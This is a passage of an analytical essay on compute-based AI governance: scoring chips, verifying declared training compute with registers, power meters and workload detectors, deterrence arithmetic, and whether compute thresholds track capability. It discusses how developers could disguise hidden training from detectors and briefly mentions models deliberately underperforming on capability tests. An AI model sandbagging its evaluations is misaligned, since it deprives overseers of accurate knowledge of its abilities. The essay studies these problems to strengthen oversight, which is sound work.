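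There are two ways to make the H200 the new 1.00. The publisher can divide all the old scores by the H200's old score of 1.26, or recalculate them with the H200's specifications as the reference values. With KunlunMeta's weights, the results are:

| | Old score (H100 = 1) | Divided by 1.26 | Recalculated from the H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| H100 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
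| H20 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Ascend 910B | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| One H20, in Ascends | 1.48 | 1.48 | 1.38 |

Dividing leaves an H20 worth 1.48 Ascends. Recalculating cuts this to 1.38, because larger reference values for memory make each gigabyte count for less. Openly moving ten percentage points of weight from memory size to speed would have almost the same effect:

- H20: 0.75 + 0.10 × (0.15 − 1.20) ≈ 0.65
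- Ascend 910B: 0.51 + 0.10 × (0.38 − 0.80) ≈ 0.47
- One H20 ≈ 1.38 Ascends

So a publisher could change the weights while appearing only to update the reference chip. H100 owners would want the recalculation because it leaves them with 6% more units than division would, and H20 owners would oppose it.

Li and colleagues would treat an uneven change as a new version of the system, with a published table for converting old scores. Their specification also offers a single factor for converting historical values, about 0.82 in this case, but it cannot replace the table because it would put the H20 at 0.62 instead of the recalculated 0.56.

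The publisher could avoid this difficulty by raising each ratio to the power of its weight and multiplying the results, instead of adding weighted ratios. Changing the reference chip would then divide all scores by the same number, so an H20 would be worth 1.06 Ascends whether the reference was the H100, the H200 or any other chip. SPEC, an industry body that publishes processor benchmarks, combines its results this way. The weights would still affect how chips compare, but the publisher could change them only openly.

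### Who decides, and how quickly

| Who revises | A dated example of pace | Openness | Whose interests weigh on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index firms | Libor's main dollar rates ended in June 2023, six years after a British regulator called for a move away from them | Published methods, consultation on major changes | Data customers and investors, some of whom trade |
| Exchanges | CME dropped its converted unit for GPU-hours within five months of May 2026 | Public filings, little consultation | Large traders, whose fees the exchange needs |
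| Legislatures | Congress refused in 2003 to repeal controls that Clinton had wanted to end in 2001 | Public debates and votes | Voters and lobbyists |
| European Commission | It raised a draft threshold from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP between April and July 2025 | Public consultation | Companies that supply the technical evidence |
| CEN-CENELEC, Europe's standards bodies | They missed an April 2025 deadline for AI standards that the Commission requested in May 2023 | Comments through national bodies | Companies that send experts |
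| ISO/IEC, the international standards bodies | Their AI committee, founded in 2017, published its basic terms in 2022 | Comments through national bodies | Companies that send experts |
| NIST, the US standards agency | It published an AI risk framework in January 2023, two years after Congress asked for one | Free public drafts | The government of the day |
| Chinese standards bodies | They issued YD/T 6693 on March 11, 2026, and it took effect on June 1 | Public abstracts, but full texts are harder to get | The industry ministry and large telecoms companies |

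These examples aren't all alike, since ending Libor was far harder than choosing a draft threshold. Still, the formal bodies are too slow to name a reference chip, because NVIDIA brings out a new generation about every two years and ISO may leave five years between reviews of a standard. They are better suited to setting methods that outlast any chip, such as those for measuring dense speed or recording utilisation.

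Index firms can make changes fastest because they need no one's vote. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of market regulators, published principles for financial benchmarks in 2013. Index firms that follow them explain major changes, consult their users and plan for the end of an index. The principles don't forbid a self-interested change, and they bind a firm only where a regulator or contract requires it. An exchange can protect traders further by letting open contracts run to expiry on the old method and applying the new one only to contracts for later months.

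Legislatures are the most accountable, but they can lock in a bad unit. Congress wrote CTP into a defence law in 1997. In January 2001 Clinton said he favoured ending the computer controls because they lacked a meaningful standard, but the law obliged him to keep them. The House rejected a repeal in May 2003 by 217 to 207. The 2006 switch to APP required a report to Congress, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the report didn't fully meet the law's requirements.

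In the EU's AI Act, legislators set the threshold of 10^25 FLOP and let the European Commission change it as algorithms and hardware improve. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object to a change and can extend that by another three. This is much faster than passing a new law, and elected politicians can still stop a change that mainly suits industry. But the Commission needs a clear statement of the harm it is trying to prevent, or it could start adjusting the threshold to follow the market, as American officials did with MTOPS.

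A legislature could avoid discretion altogether by writing a schedule of increases into the law, but the right schedule is hard to know in advance. If American officials had set a schedule in 2006 that continued the annual doubling of the MTOPS years, it would have raised the limit from 0.75 weighted teraflops to about 1,500 by 2017, when the actual limit was 16.

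## Whether an outsider can check the count

Officials compare a threshold with a count that usually comes from the developer, who has a reason to keep it low. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, separates two tasks for an auditor. The first is to confirm that the declared work took place as the company described it, and the second is to rule out undeclared work, whether on chips the auditor knows about or on hidden ones.

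### What each kind of record proves

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase records and chip registers | The most compute that the listed chips could supply | Unlisted chips, and how hard the listed ones worked |
| Cloud bills | How many chips a customer rented, and for how long | Utilisation, and rentals from other providers |
| Electricity meters | How much energy a site used | What the energy was for |
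| Training logs | The developer's account of a run | Whether the account is true and complete |
| Inspection | Which chips are there that day | What they did before and will do afterwards |
| Signed measurements from the chip | Which chip sent a reading, and that nobody changed it later | Whether the reading was right to begin with |

A cloud bill is better evidence than a training log, because the provider wants payment for every hour. But a developer that owns its data centres receives no bill. A signed measurement depends on a secret key stored in the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could sign false readings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) raises this problem for chips that report their own location.

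Electricity use is a poor way to find hidden data centres. Ten thousand H100s at their rated 700 watts draw 7 megawatts, before counting cooling and other equipment. A utility would notice a load of that size, but *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate, probably too low, of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. The load alone doesn't show which of them do AI work. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory, since the supply chain is narrow. Inspectors could count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to check that none leave.

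### Two limits on the same total

A chip register and power meter readings each give an upper limit on the compute a site could have done. If different people keep the two records, a company would have to falsify both to hide a large discrepancy.

Suppose a register lists 10,000 A100s, the chips ran for 30 days, and a meter shows an average of 200 watts per chip. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the energy an A100 uses for arithmetic. A 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers the chip was multiplying.

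- Ceiling from the register: 10,000 × 2.59 × 10^6 seconds × 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s ≈ 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP
- Energy used: 10,000 × 200 watts × 2.59 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 5.2 × 10^12 joules
- At 2.19 picojoules per operation: 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP
- At 1.10 picojoules per operation: 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The meter reading lowers the ceiling from 8.1 to 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company declares 2.4 × 10^24, that figure is consistent with the electricity bill, but so is a total almost twice as large. The ceiling also assumes 16-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits, the most energy-efficient operations used about 0.79 picojoules each, which would allow 6.6 × 10^24 operations.

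The lower figure is not a guaranteed minimum, because chips also use electricity while they wait or do useless work. A customer who suspects a provider of overstating its compute therefore can't rely on the meter alone. But the meter can be used to detect chips missing from the register. The server version of the A100 is rated at 400 watts, so 10,000 of them should draw no more than about 4 megawatts. If the chips' supply carried 5 megawatts, the register would be incomplete.

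Kimpson and colleagues also tested how much work a dishonest operator could hide. They ran pairs of jobs on an A100, with both jobs in each pair using the same total energy. In the most successful pair, the dishonest job completed the declared work plus hidden work equal to 41% of what the chip could do at 16 bits in that time. Their theoretical limit is 116%, which can exceed 100% because the hidden work can run at 8 bits.

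The limit falls to 5.9% if the auditor can re-run the declared work under the same conditions and make several assumptions about the hidden work and the state of the chip. The auditor would need to know the chip's clock speed, which no outsider can yet observe reliably, and without it re-running the work barely helps. If the 5.9% figure carried over to 10,000 A100s, which nobody has tested, it would still allow about 5.8 × 10^24 hidden operations a year, several times the ceiling that MIRI's draft agreement sets for a training run. The researchers also used the chip's own energy counter. An outside meter would include the energy used by cooling and power conversion, making the estimate less precise.

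### Checking the declared work

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early design for a complete inspection system. Each chip's built-in software would occasionally save a snapshot of the model parameters stored in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and repeat parts of the training to check that the run described in the transcript could have produced the snapshots. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large unregistered stock.

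Random sampling keeps the number of inspections manageable. Suppose that a company has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. If every chip involved holds a telltale snapshot, inspecting 300 chips gives a 95% chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

If only half of the 1,000 chips still hold such a snapshot, the inspectors need to inspect about 600 chips. The sample size depends almost entirely on the share of chips involved, so 300 inspections would also be enough for a million chips if 1% were involved. Detecting a run on 0.1% of the chips would take about 3,000 inspections.

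Shavit presents the scheme as a set of open problems. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and someone with enough of them could train a model outside the scheme.

Scher and Thiergart describe a method they call compute accounting. A data centre registers what its chips do, a verifier confirms part of the record, and the company then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. The unexplained share has to be small. If a verifier could account for 90% of the hours on 10,000 H100s, the remaining 10% would supply about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP a year at 40% utilisation, enough to exceed the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

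Confirming the record may require re-running some of the work in a data centre that both sides trust, and none exists yet. Scher and Thiergart also propose limiting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still send text to customers, but the groups couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors could enforce this limit without seeing the company's code.

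In a paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues list six sources of evidence that could be used to check one another. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that record data passing between chips, and sensors for quantities such as power. The others are national intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with staff. Whistleblower programmes could start soonest, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around the technical methods until researchers have developed them much further.

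*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a cluster's data traffic without needing a processor that both sides trust. An auditor would still have to work out whether the declared jobs account for the recorded traffic. The method can't find undeclared clusters.

### Telling training from other work

In several recent experiments, researchers tried to recognise training without reading the developer's code or data. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used once-a-second readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. An operator who controls the software could falsify these, so the method requires tamper-proof readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that requirement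 by measuring the current with a sensor clamped around the chip's power cables.

Both teams gave their software labelled examples of AI training to learn from. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead recorded only the permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used the signal from a single meter for a whole site. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, which makes the site's power use rise and fall rhythmically.

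| | Undisguised work | Disguised training | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy over all their runs | 43–87% in the hardest cases | Nine GPU models |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | 48–88% in the hardest case, at least 98% with an extra rule | One H200 |
| Kimpson | At least 99.9% of training periods flagged | All 188 hidden episodes of one kind caught | One H200, small model |
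| Kimpson, Baker and Graham | At least 96% of runs detected in five minutes | At least 87% of runs caught within a day | Simulated power data |

These percentages aren't directly comparable because the tests used different disguises and lengths of observation. None of the operators adapted to the detector over months, the way a government with a strong motive might. The detectors identify the type of work but don't count operations.

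False alarms are a bigger problem than the accuracy figures suggest. Rahman and Tajdari's detector caught 98.9% of training but also flagged 3.06% of other work. Suppose that 100 chips out of 10,000 are secretly being used for training. The detector would flag 99 of them along with about 303 chips doing other work, so about three out of four alarms would be false. Repeating the test would help only if the errors were random, and a legitimate job that resembles training might set off the alarm every time.

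Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. A single alarm gives only a rough rate, but at that rate 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 alarms an hour. A site-level meter produces far fewer alarms because each site has only one meter. In the simulations, the day-long test had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run, though other work with a similar rhythm could also trigger it.

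Missed training can be harder to notice than a false alarm. Kimpson found that if the recording of permitted work that the monitor learns from also contains training, the monitor may learn to treat training as normal. It then misses hidden training but raises no false alarms during permitted work, so it appears to work well. Inspectors would have to control the conditions under which they make the recording.

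Even an imperfect detector can force cheaters to train more slowly or use more compute. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. Hiding from the strongest form of the site-level meter took 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result, at least in small training runs. A developer with a limited number of chips might not have that much extra compute.

### When cheating doesn't pay

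An auditor doesn't have to check everything if the penalty is large enough. Cheating has no expected profit when

chance of a check × chance that the check detects it × penalty ≥ gain from cheating

Li and colleagues apply this condition to the D-PIN network, where a provider could earn more by claiming more compute than it has. Their ten servers total 59.5 units. At an illustrative 1.5 yuan per unit-hour, they would earn 2,142 yuan a day if fully used, so overstating their capacity by 20% would bring in an extra 428 yuan. Suppose that a check detects the overstatement 90% of the time and that the penalty is exclusion from the network, which the paper values at 880,000 yuan. The necessary chance of a check on any day is then

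428 ÷ (0.9 × 880,000) ≈ 0.0005

One check every five years would be enough. (Li and colleagues get 0.0006 because they put daily revenue at about 2,400 yuan.) D-PIN's design specifies a quick test every five minutes.

But the penalty is probably too high. It represents a year's lost revenue, at a price that covers only electricity. An excluded owner would no longer pay for that electricity and could rent the servers out elsewhere. With a penalty of 10,000 yuan, the network would need a check about every three weeks, and with 1,000 yuan, about every two days. D-PIN's schedule would still be frequent enough if the checks work.

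The 90% detection rate is also an assumption. In D-PIN's quick test, a server must multiply two matrices and return the right answer before a deadline. If the deadline is generous, a server with less capacity than it claims may pass as often as an honest one. Qazi (2026), in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, proves that pass-or-fail checks can't deter a profitable form of cheating unless the cheating makes failure more likely. When it doesn't, more frequent checks or larger fines would punish honest and dishonest providers alike.

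The same reasoning applies to a developer that understates its compute. Suppose that a false report would save it €5 million in compliance costs, that the regulator checks one report in ten, and that a check finds the error half the time. The chance of detection is then 5%, so the penalty has to be at least €100 million to deter it. The maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it reaches €100 million only if turnover exceeds €3.3 billion. For a start-up facing a maximum fine of €15 million, the chance of detection would have to be at least one in three. The Commission can also require a developer to withdraw a model, and losing access to the European market could be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

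The auditor also needs a reason to be honest. *Rationally Analyzing Shelby* (2025) examines a data-storage network whose participants audit one another. Audits alone didn't guarantee honest behaviour, but adding occasional checks on the auditors did. The Chicago Board of Trade had a similar problem with grain inspectors paid by the elevators. An auditor chosen and paid by an AI developer would have the same conflict of interest.

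### Who may check in 2026

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. Its first steps include requests for information. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer that supplies false or incomplete information.

Developers must document each model's training compute, training time and energy consumption. These figures could give the Commission two estimates of the compute used in the same run, as in the A100 example. But a developer that doesn't know its energy consumption may calculate it from the compute. The energy figure then provides no independent check, and the Commission would have to ask for the meter readings.

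In the United States, Illinois has an audit law and California has a register of auditors. Some developers have also promised to admit outside evaluators. How much this helps with counting compute depends on what the outsiders can see. Someone who receives only the finished model can test its abilities but can't work out how many operations went into it. Working that out requires records of chip-hours and measured utilisation, preferably confirmed by a cloud provider or a meter that the developer doesn't control.

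No outside group appears to have published an estimate of training compute for any closed frontier model released in 2026. To calculate the total, outsiders need either the model's size and the amount of training data, or the number of chips and the running time. Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3.1 to calculate it both ways. The lack of estimates for closed models doesn't suggest that any developer has misreported its compute, but if one had, the public would have no independent figure with which to challenge the report.

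## Whether an amount of compute predicts what a model can do

Even if auditors could verify every operation in a training run, most regulators would care about the total only as an indicator of what the finished model can do. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that regulators have no better indicator before a model exists. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls legal compute thresholds "shortsighted" because the relationship between compute and risk keeps changing. Both accept that the link is imperfect and disagree mainly about how regulators can still use it.

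### The evidence for a link

By 2020 researchers had found that language models' errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve as developers use more training compute. These curves, known as scaling laws, encouraged companies to spend more on training. But they don't describe the abilities a regulator cares about, such as finding flaws in software.

A capability index allows a more direct test. Ho and colleagues relate a model's score C to its training compute F:

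C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the developer's methods. The value of k was estimated from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models of one generation share the same methods and differ mainly in size. The average k is 0.168, so ten times the compute raises the score by 0.168 × ln 10 ≈ 0.39. That is roughly nine points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or eight months of progress by the best models. The estimate rests on only twelve models and varies between generations. A tenfold increase in compute adds about 11 points for Llama 2 but only 7 for Llama 3.1.

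OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4 (pre-training is the main training run on text). The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, fitted a similar line to eight Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the line predicts. The scores that Ho and colleagues published are consistent with this, since GPT-4.5 is 0.49 above GPT-4 and compute alone should have added 0.39. But the models came out almost two years apart, and at the usual pace better methods should have added nearly 0.6 more. GPT-4.5 therefore supports the link between compute and capability, but it also shows that capability depends heavily on other factors.

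### How fast the compute requirement falls

As methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from about 3-fold to 60-fold, partly because they measure different things.

Ho and colleagues looked at the most capable models of each period and found that b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 a year. This factor depends heavily on k, which is 0.168 here. If k is smaller, extra compute raises the score less, so more of the progress must come from better methods. The factor is about 4 with the Llama 2 slope and 20 with the Llama 3.1 slope.

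MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) instead tracks, for each level of capability, the successive models that reached it with the least compute so far. The median rate across levels is a 16-fold reduction in compute per year. An average across levels, weighted at the author's discretion, is about 60-fold.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | What it tracks |
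|---|---|---|
| Study led by Anson Ho, 2024 | 3 times | Pre-training compute, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times (range 1–50) | Most capable models at release |
| Ho and colleagues | 9 times (range 3–40) | Models with the best methods at release |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | Cheapest model at each level, with post-training, 2023–2025 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | The same |

MIRI's rates may be too high, because developers may have tuned newer models to the tests and because reasoning models do some of their computing when they answer, which a count of training compute leaves out. The author forecasts a lower rate for the following year, about 20 times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

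A cap has to hold against whoever can reach the forbidden level with the least compute. So the catch-up rate that MIRI tries to measure is more relevant to a cap than the pace of the leading laboratories, even though MIRI's numbers are less certain.

### A cap that holds capability constant

Suppose that a regulator caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP and wants to allow the same capability two years later. The new cap is 10^26 divided by the square of the yearly rate. The last column gives the rent for a run of that size, at $2.50 per H100 hour and 40% utilisation:

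| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cap after two years | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | $19 million |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | $4.9 million |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP | $680,000 |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP | $49,000 |

If the rate is 3 times a year, only well-funded companies could afford such a run. If it is 60 times a year, 16 H100s could complete the run in about seven weeks, and MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone own a cluster of that size without declaring it.

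Capability would keep rising even if the regulator left the cap at 10^26. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone add about 0.3 to the score each year, compared with 0.55 for the best models when compute also grows. A fixed cap would therefore slow progress by a little less than half.

A cap on compute might also slow AI progress by limiting the search for better methods, which itself takes compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. A cap on a company's total compute would restrict those experiments, but a cap on each training run would still let the company run as many small experiments as it liked.

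Officials also face pressure to raise thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028 developers will have trained 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26. Lowering a threshold as methods improve would cover still more models, many from small companies. Raising it would save work but exempt models more capable than those it originally covered.

### Distillation and compute in use

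Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimates because a small model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model it imitates. A regulator can't exclude them, since distillation is one way to stay below a threshold. The law firm Fenwick points out in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that the EU can still classify such a model by other means, such as benchmarks.

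Distillation undermines a compute cap less if the cap takes effect before anyone trains the large teacher model, because there is then no teacher to copy. Once the teacher exists, its abilities spread quickly. Epoch AI expects anything the best models can do to be widely available without restrictions in under a year.

Users can also improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites research in which using ten times the compute per answer improved results as much as using 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold, even though the first model's training compute would not change. The gains often level off after compute per answer has risen a hundredfold or a thousandfold, and they are largest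 for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

Ord also points out that using this kind of capability widely takes a lot of compute. If each answer takes 100 times the compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. A limit on the number of chips would then restrict how much a company could do with its model, even if a limit on training runs did not. But a chip limit would do little to stop someone who needs only one dangerous answer.

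In the February 2025 version of *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord expected that spending more compute on running models would "derail" governance based on training-compute thresholds. He changed this to "potentially undermine" in the October version. The milder wording seems right, because a model's training still determines much of what it can do with extra time.

### The case of GPT-5

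When GPT-4 was the leading model, the best language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, as Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued, but GPT-5 broke that pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although the exact amounts are uncertain. GPT-5 came out only six months after GPT-4.5 and scored 0.56 higher on the scale of Ho and colleagues, a gain that normally takes about a year. A compute threshold set between the two models' totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, even though GPT-5 is more capable.

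Epoch AI attributes the change to post-training. Developers previously used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From late 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made extra post-training improve performance so much that a developer could cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who spends $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training gets the same performance that previously required $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.

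This was probably a one-time saving. According to one estimate that Epoch AI mentions, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, and further increases would add substantially to the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-4.5. Outsiders can't check this prediction because there is no published compute estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

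### Hooker's criticism and the defence

Hooker wrote before GPT-5 but anticipated much of this. She argues that better data, post-training and compute used when running a model can all substitute for training compute. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with under 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She thinks scaling laws don't solve the problem, because they predict a model's error at predicting text, often based on fewer than 100 models, while specific abilities can improve erratically. She also complains that no government has justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26 operations as a threshold. A former American rule set a lower threshold of 10^23 for biological models, and one model exceeded it by a factor of six without appearing more dangerous than earlier ones.

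Some of Hooker's evidence concerns parameters, which aren't the same as compute. She notes that a model with 8 billion parameters beat one with 176 billion. But the smaller model may have used more training compute. By the 6 × P × D formula, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, while a 176-billion-parameter model trained on 0.4 trillion takes 4.2 × 10^23. Hooker also led a research group at Cohere, an AI developer that such rules could cover, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* presents her argument to policymakers.

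Hooker would replace the fixed number with an index of several risk measures, rank each year's models on it, and examine the top 5% to 10%. This would keep up with technical change, but a developer couldn't know before training whether its model would be included. The cut-off would also depend on how many weak models other people released. If 1,000 models came out in a year, the top 5% would be 50 models. Another 1,000 trivial variants would raise that to 100, although nothing more dangerous had appeared.

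Heim and Koessler concede that compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk. Three loose relationships connect the two: compute to errors in predicting text, those errors to abilities, and abilities to risk. If each correlation had a magnitude of 0.9 and the unexplained variation at each step were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, so compute would explain about half the variation in risk.

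Supporters of compute thresholds think compute predicts capability well enough for an initial filter. In their view, crossing the threshold should oblige a developer to notify the regulator and test its model, and the results should then determine which safeguards it needs. EU law similarly places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Officials can use user numbers to decide which platforms to examine first, even though the numbers don't show that a platform is harmful.

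Newer models weaken two of their arguments. They advised regulators to count only pre-training, since later training usually took about 1% as much compute, and at most 14% in the large models they knew of. Ord cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it developed Grok 4, so counting only pre-training would miss about half the total. They also doubted that post-training could let a model skip several generations of growth in compute. GPT-5 suggests that post-training can make up for at least a large part of one generation.

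Training compute has held up better as a filter. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes training thresholds as a useful way to pick out models that may be highly capable, but not as a system for governing a model after training. It finds that no existing threshold regime imposes duties based on the compute used to run a model.

### Effective compute

One proposed repair is to count "effective compute", the amount that an older method would have needed to match a new model's performance. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, scores 129 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while DeepSeek-V3 scores 133 with only 3.3 × 10^24. To find DeepSeek-V3's effective compute relative to Llama, a regulator would have to estimate how much more compute Llama would have needed to gain four points:

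- If ten times the compute adds 7 points: 3.8 × 10^25 × 10^(4/7) ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP
- If it adds 11 points: 3.8 × 10^25 × 10^(4/11) ≈ 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The first result is above the American threshold of 10^26 and the second is below it. The margins of error for the two scores also overlap, so the models may be equally capable, in which case the result would be 3.8 × 10^25.

Effective compute, which adjusts for better methods, is a capability score expressed in FLOP. Nobody can know it before training, and a developer could lower it by making the model do badly on the test. Heim and Koessler recommend it for companies' internal use but advise regulators against using it for now.

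### Counting compute in use

The thresholds could also be extended to inference, but a model's total inference compute mostly measures how popular it is. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes 10,000 tokens per answer. At two operations per parameter for each token, an answer takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP. A service giving 100 million answers a day would pass 10^25 FLOP in 50 days, even though no single answer was unusual. A customer who had the model attempt one difficult problem 1,000 times would use only 2 × 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of one day's total.

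A limit on each request would target that customer more directly, but the customer could split the work among several requests or accounts, or run an openly available model on rented chips. Testers could account for compute in use more easily by allowing the model as much computing per answer as a determined user could afford.

### Compute first, then a test

Under a two-stage rule like Heim and Koessler's, a capability test can exempt a harmless model that exceeds the compute threshold, but a dangerous model below the threshold may go untested. The threshold should therefore be well below the amount of compute at which officials expect danger.

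Such a margin shrinks as the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. A threshold set at a tenth of the compute used for the smallest model known to be dangerous would stay low enough to cover equally capable models for about 25 months if the compute needed fell by a factor of 3 each year. The margin would last about 15 months at a factor of 6 and about 7 months at a factor of 60.

A larger margin may not add much burden, at least near the top of the range. In the projection for 2028, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP roughly doubles the number of models above it. Officials could also require tests for any model distilled from one above the threshold, regardless of its own compute. Heim and Koessler suggest adding the number of users as a second criterion, to cover the most widely used models.

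Two-stage rules still depend on the tests, which may miss an ability, for instance because the model deliberately underperforms. The tests also come after at least part of the training, so the rules can't guarantee that nobody creates a dangerous model.

### Uses that tolerate a weak link

A company that uses futures to hedge the rent it pays for chips doesn't need compute to predict capability, because an H100 hour costs it the same whether its training run produces a capable model or a useless one. Better methods may change the demand for chips, but that affects futures prices as well as rents. A cap meant to save electricity doesn't need compute to predict capability either.

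A compute threshold can serve as a filter when compute only loosely predicts what a model can do. It works if most dangerous models are above the threshold, even if many harmless ones are too. Officials who can also designate models below the threshold can catch some of the dangerous ones it misses.

A cap on training runs that is meant to limit capability needs compute to predict capability closely, because a dangerous model trained with less compute than the cap would be legal. MIRI's draft treaty would set the cap at 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's central forecast for a single year is a 20-fold fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. If that rate held for two years, a legal run could produce a model that would take 4 × 10^26 FLOP to train with today's methods, about ten times the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. The regulator would have to keep lowering the cap to prevent this, but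 would have little idea how fast, because MIRI's forecast ranges from 2-fold to 200-fold a year.
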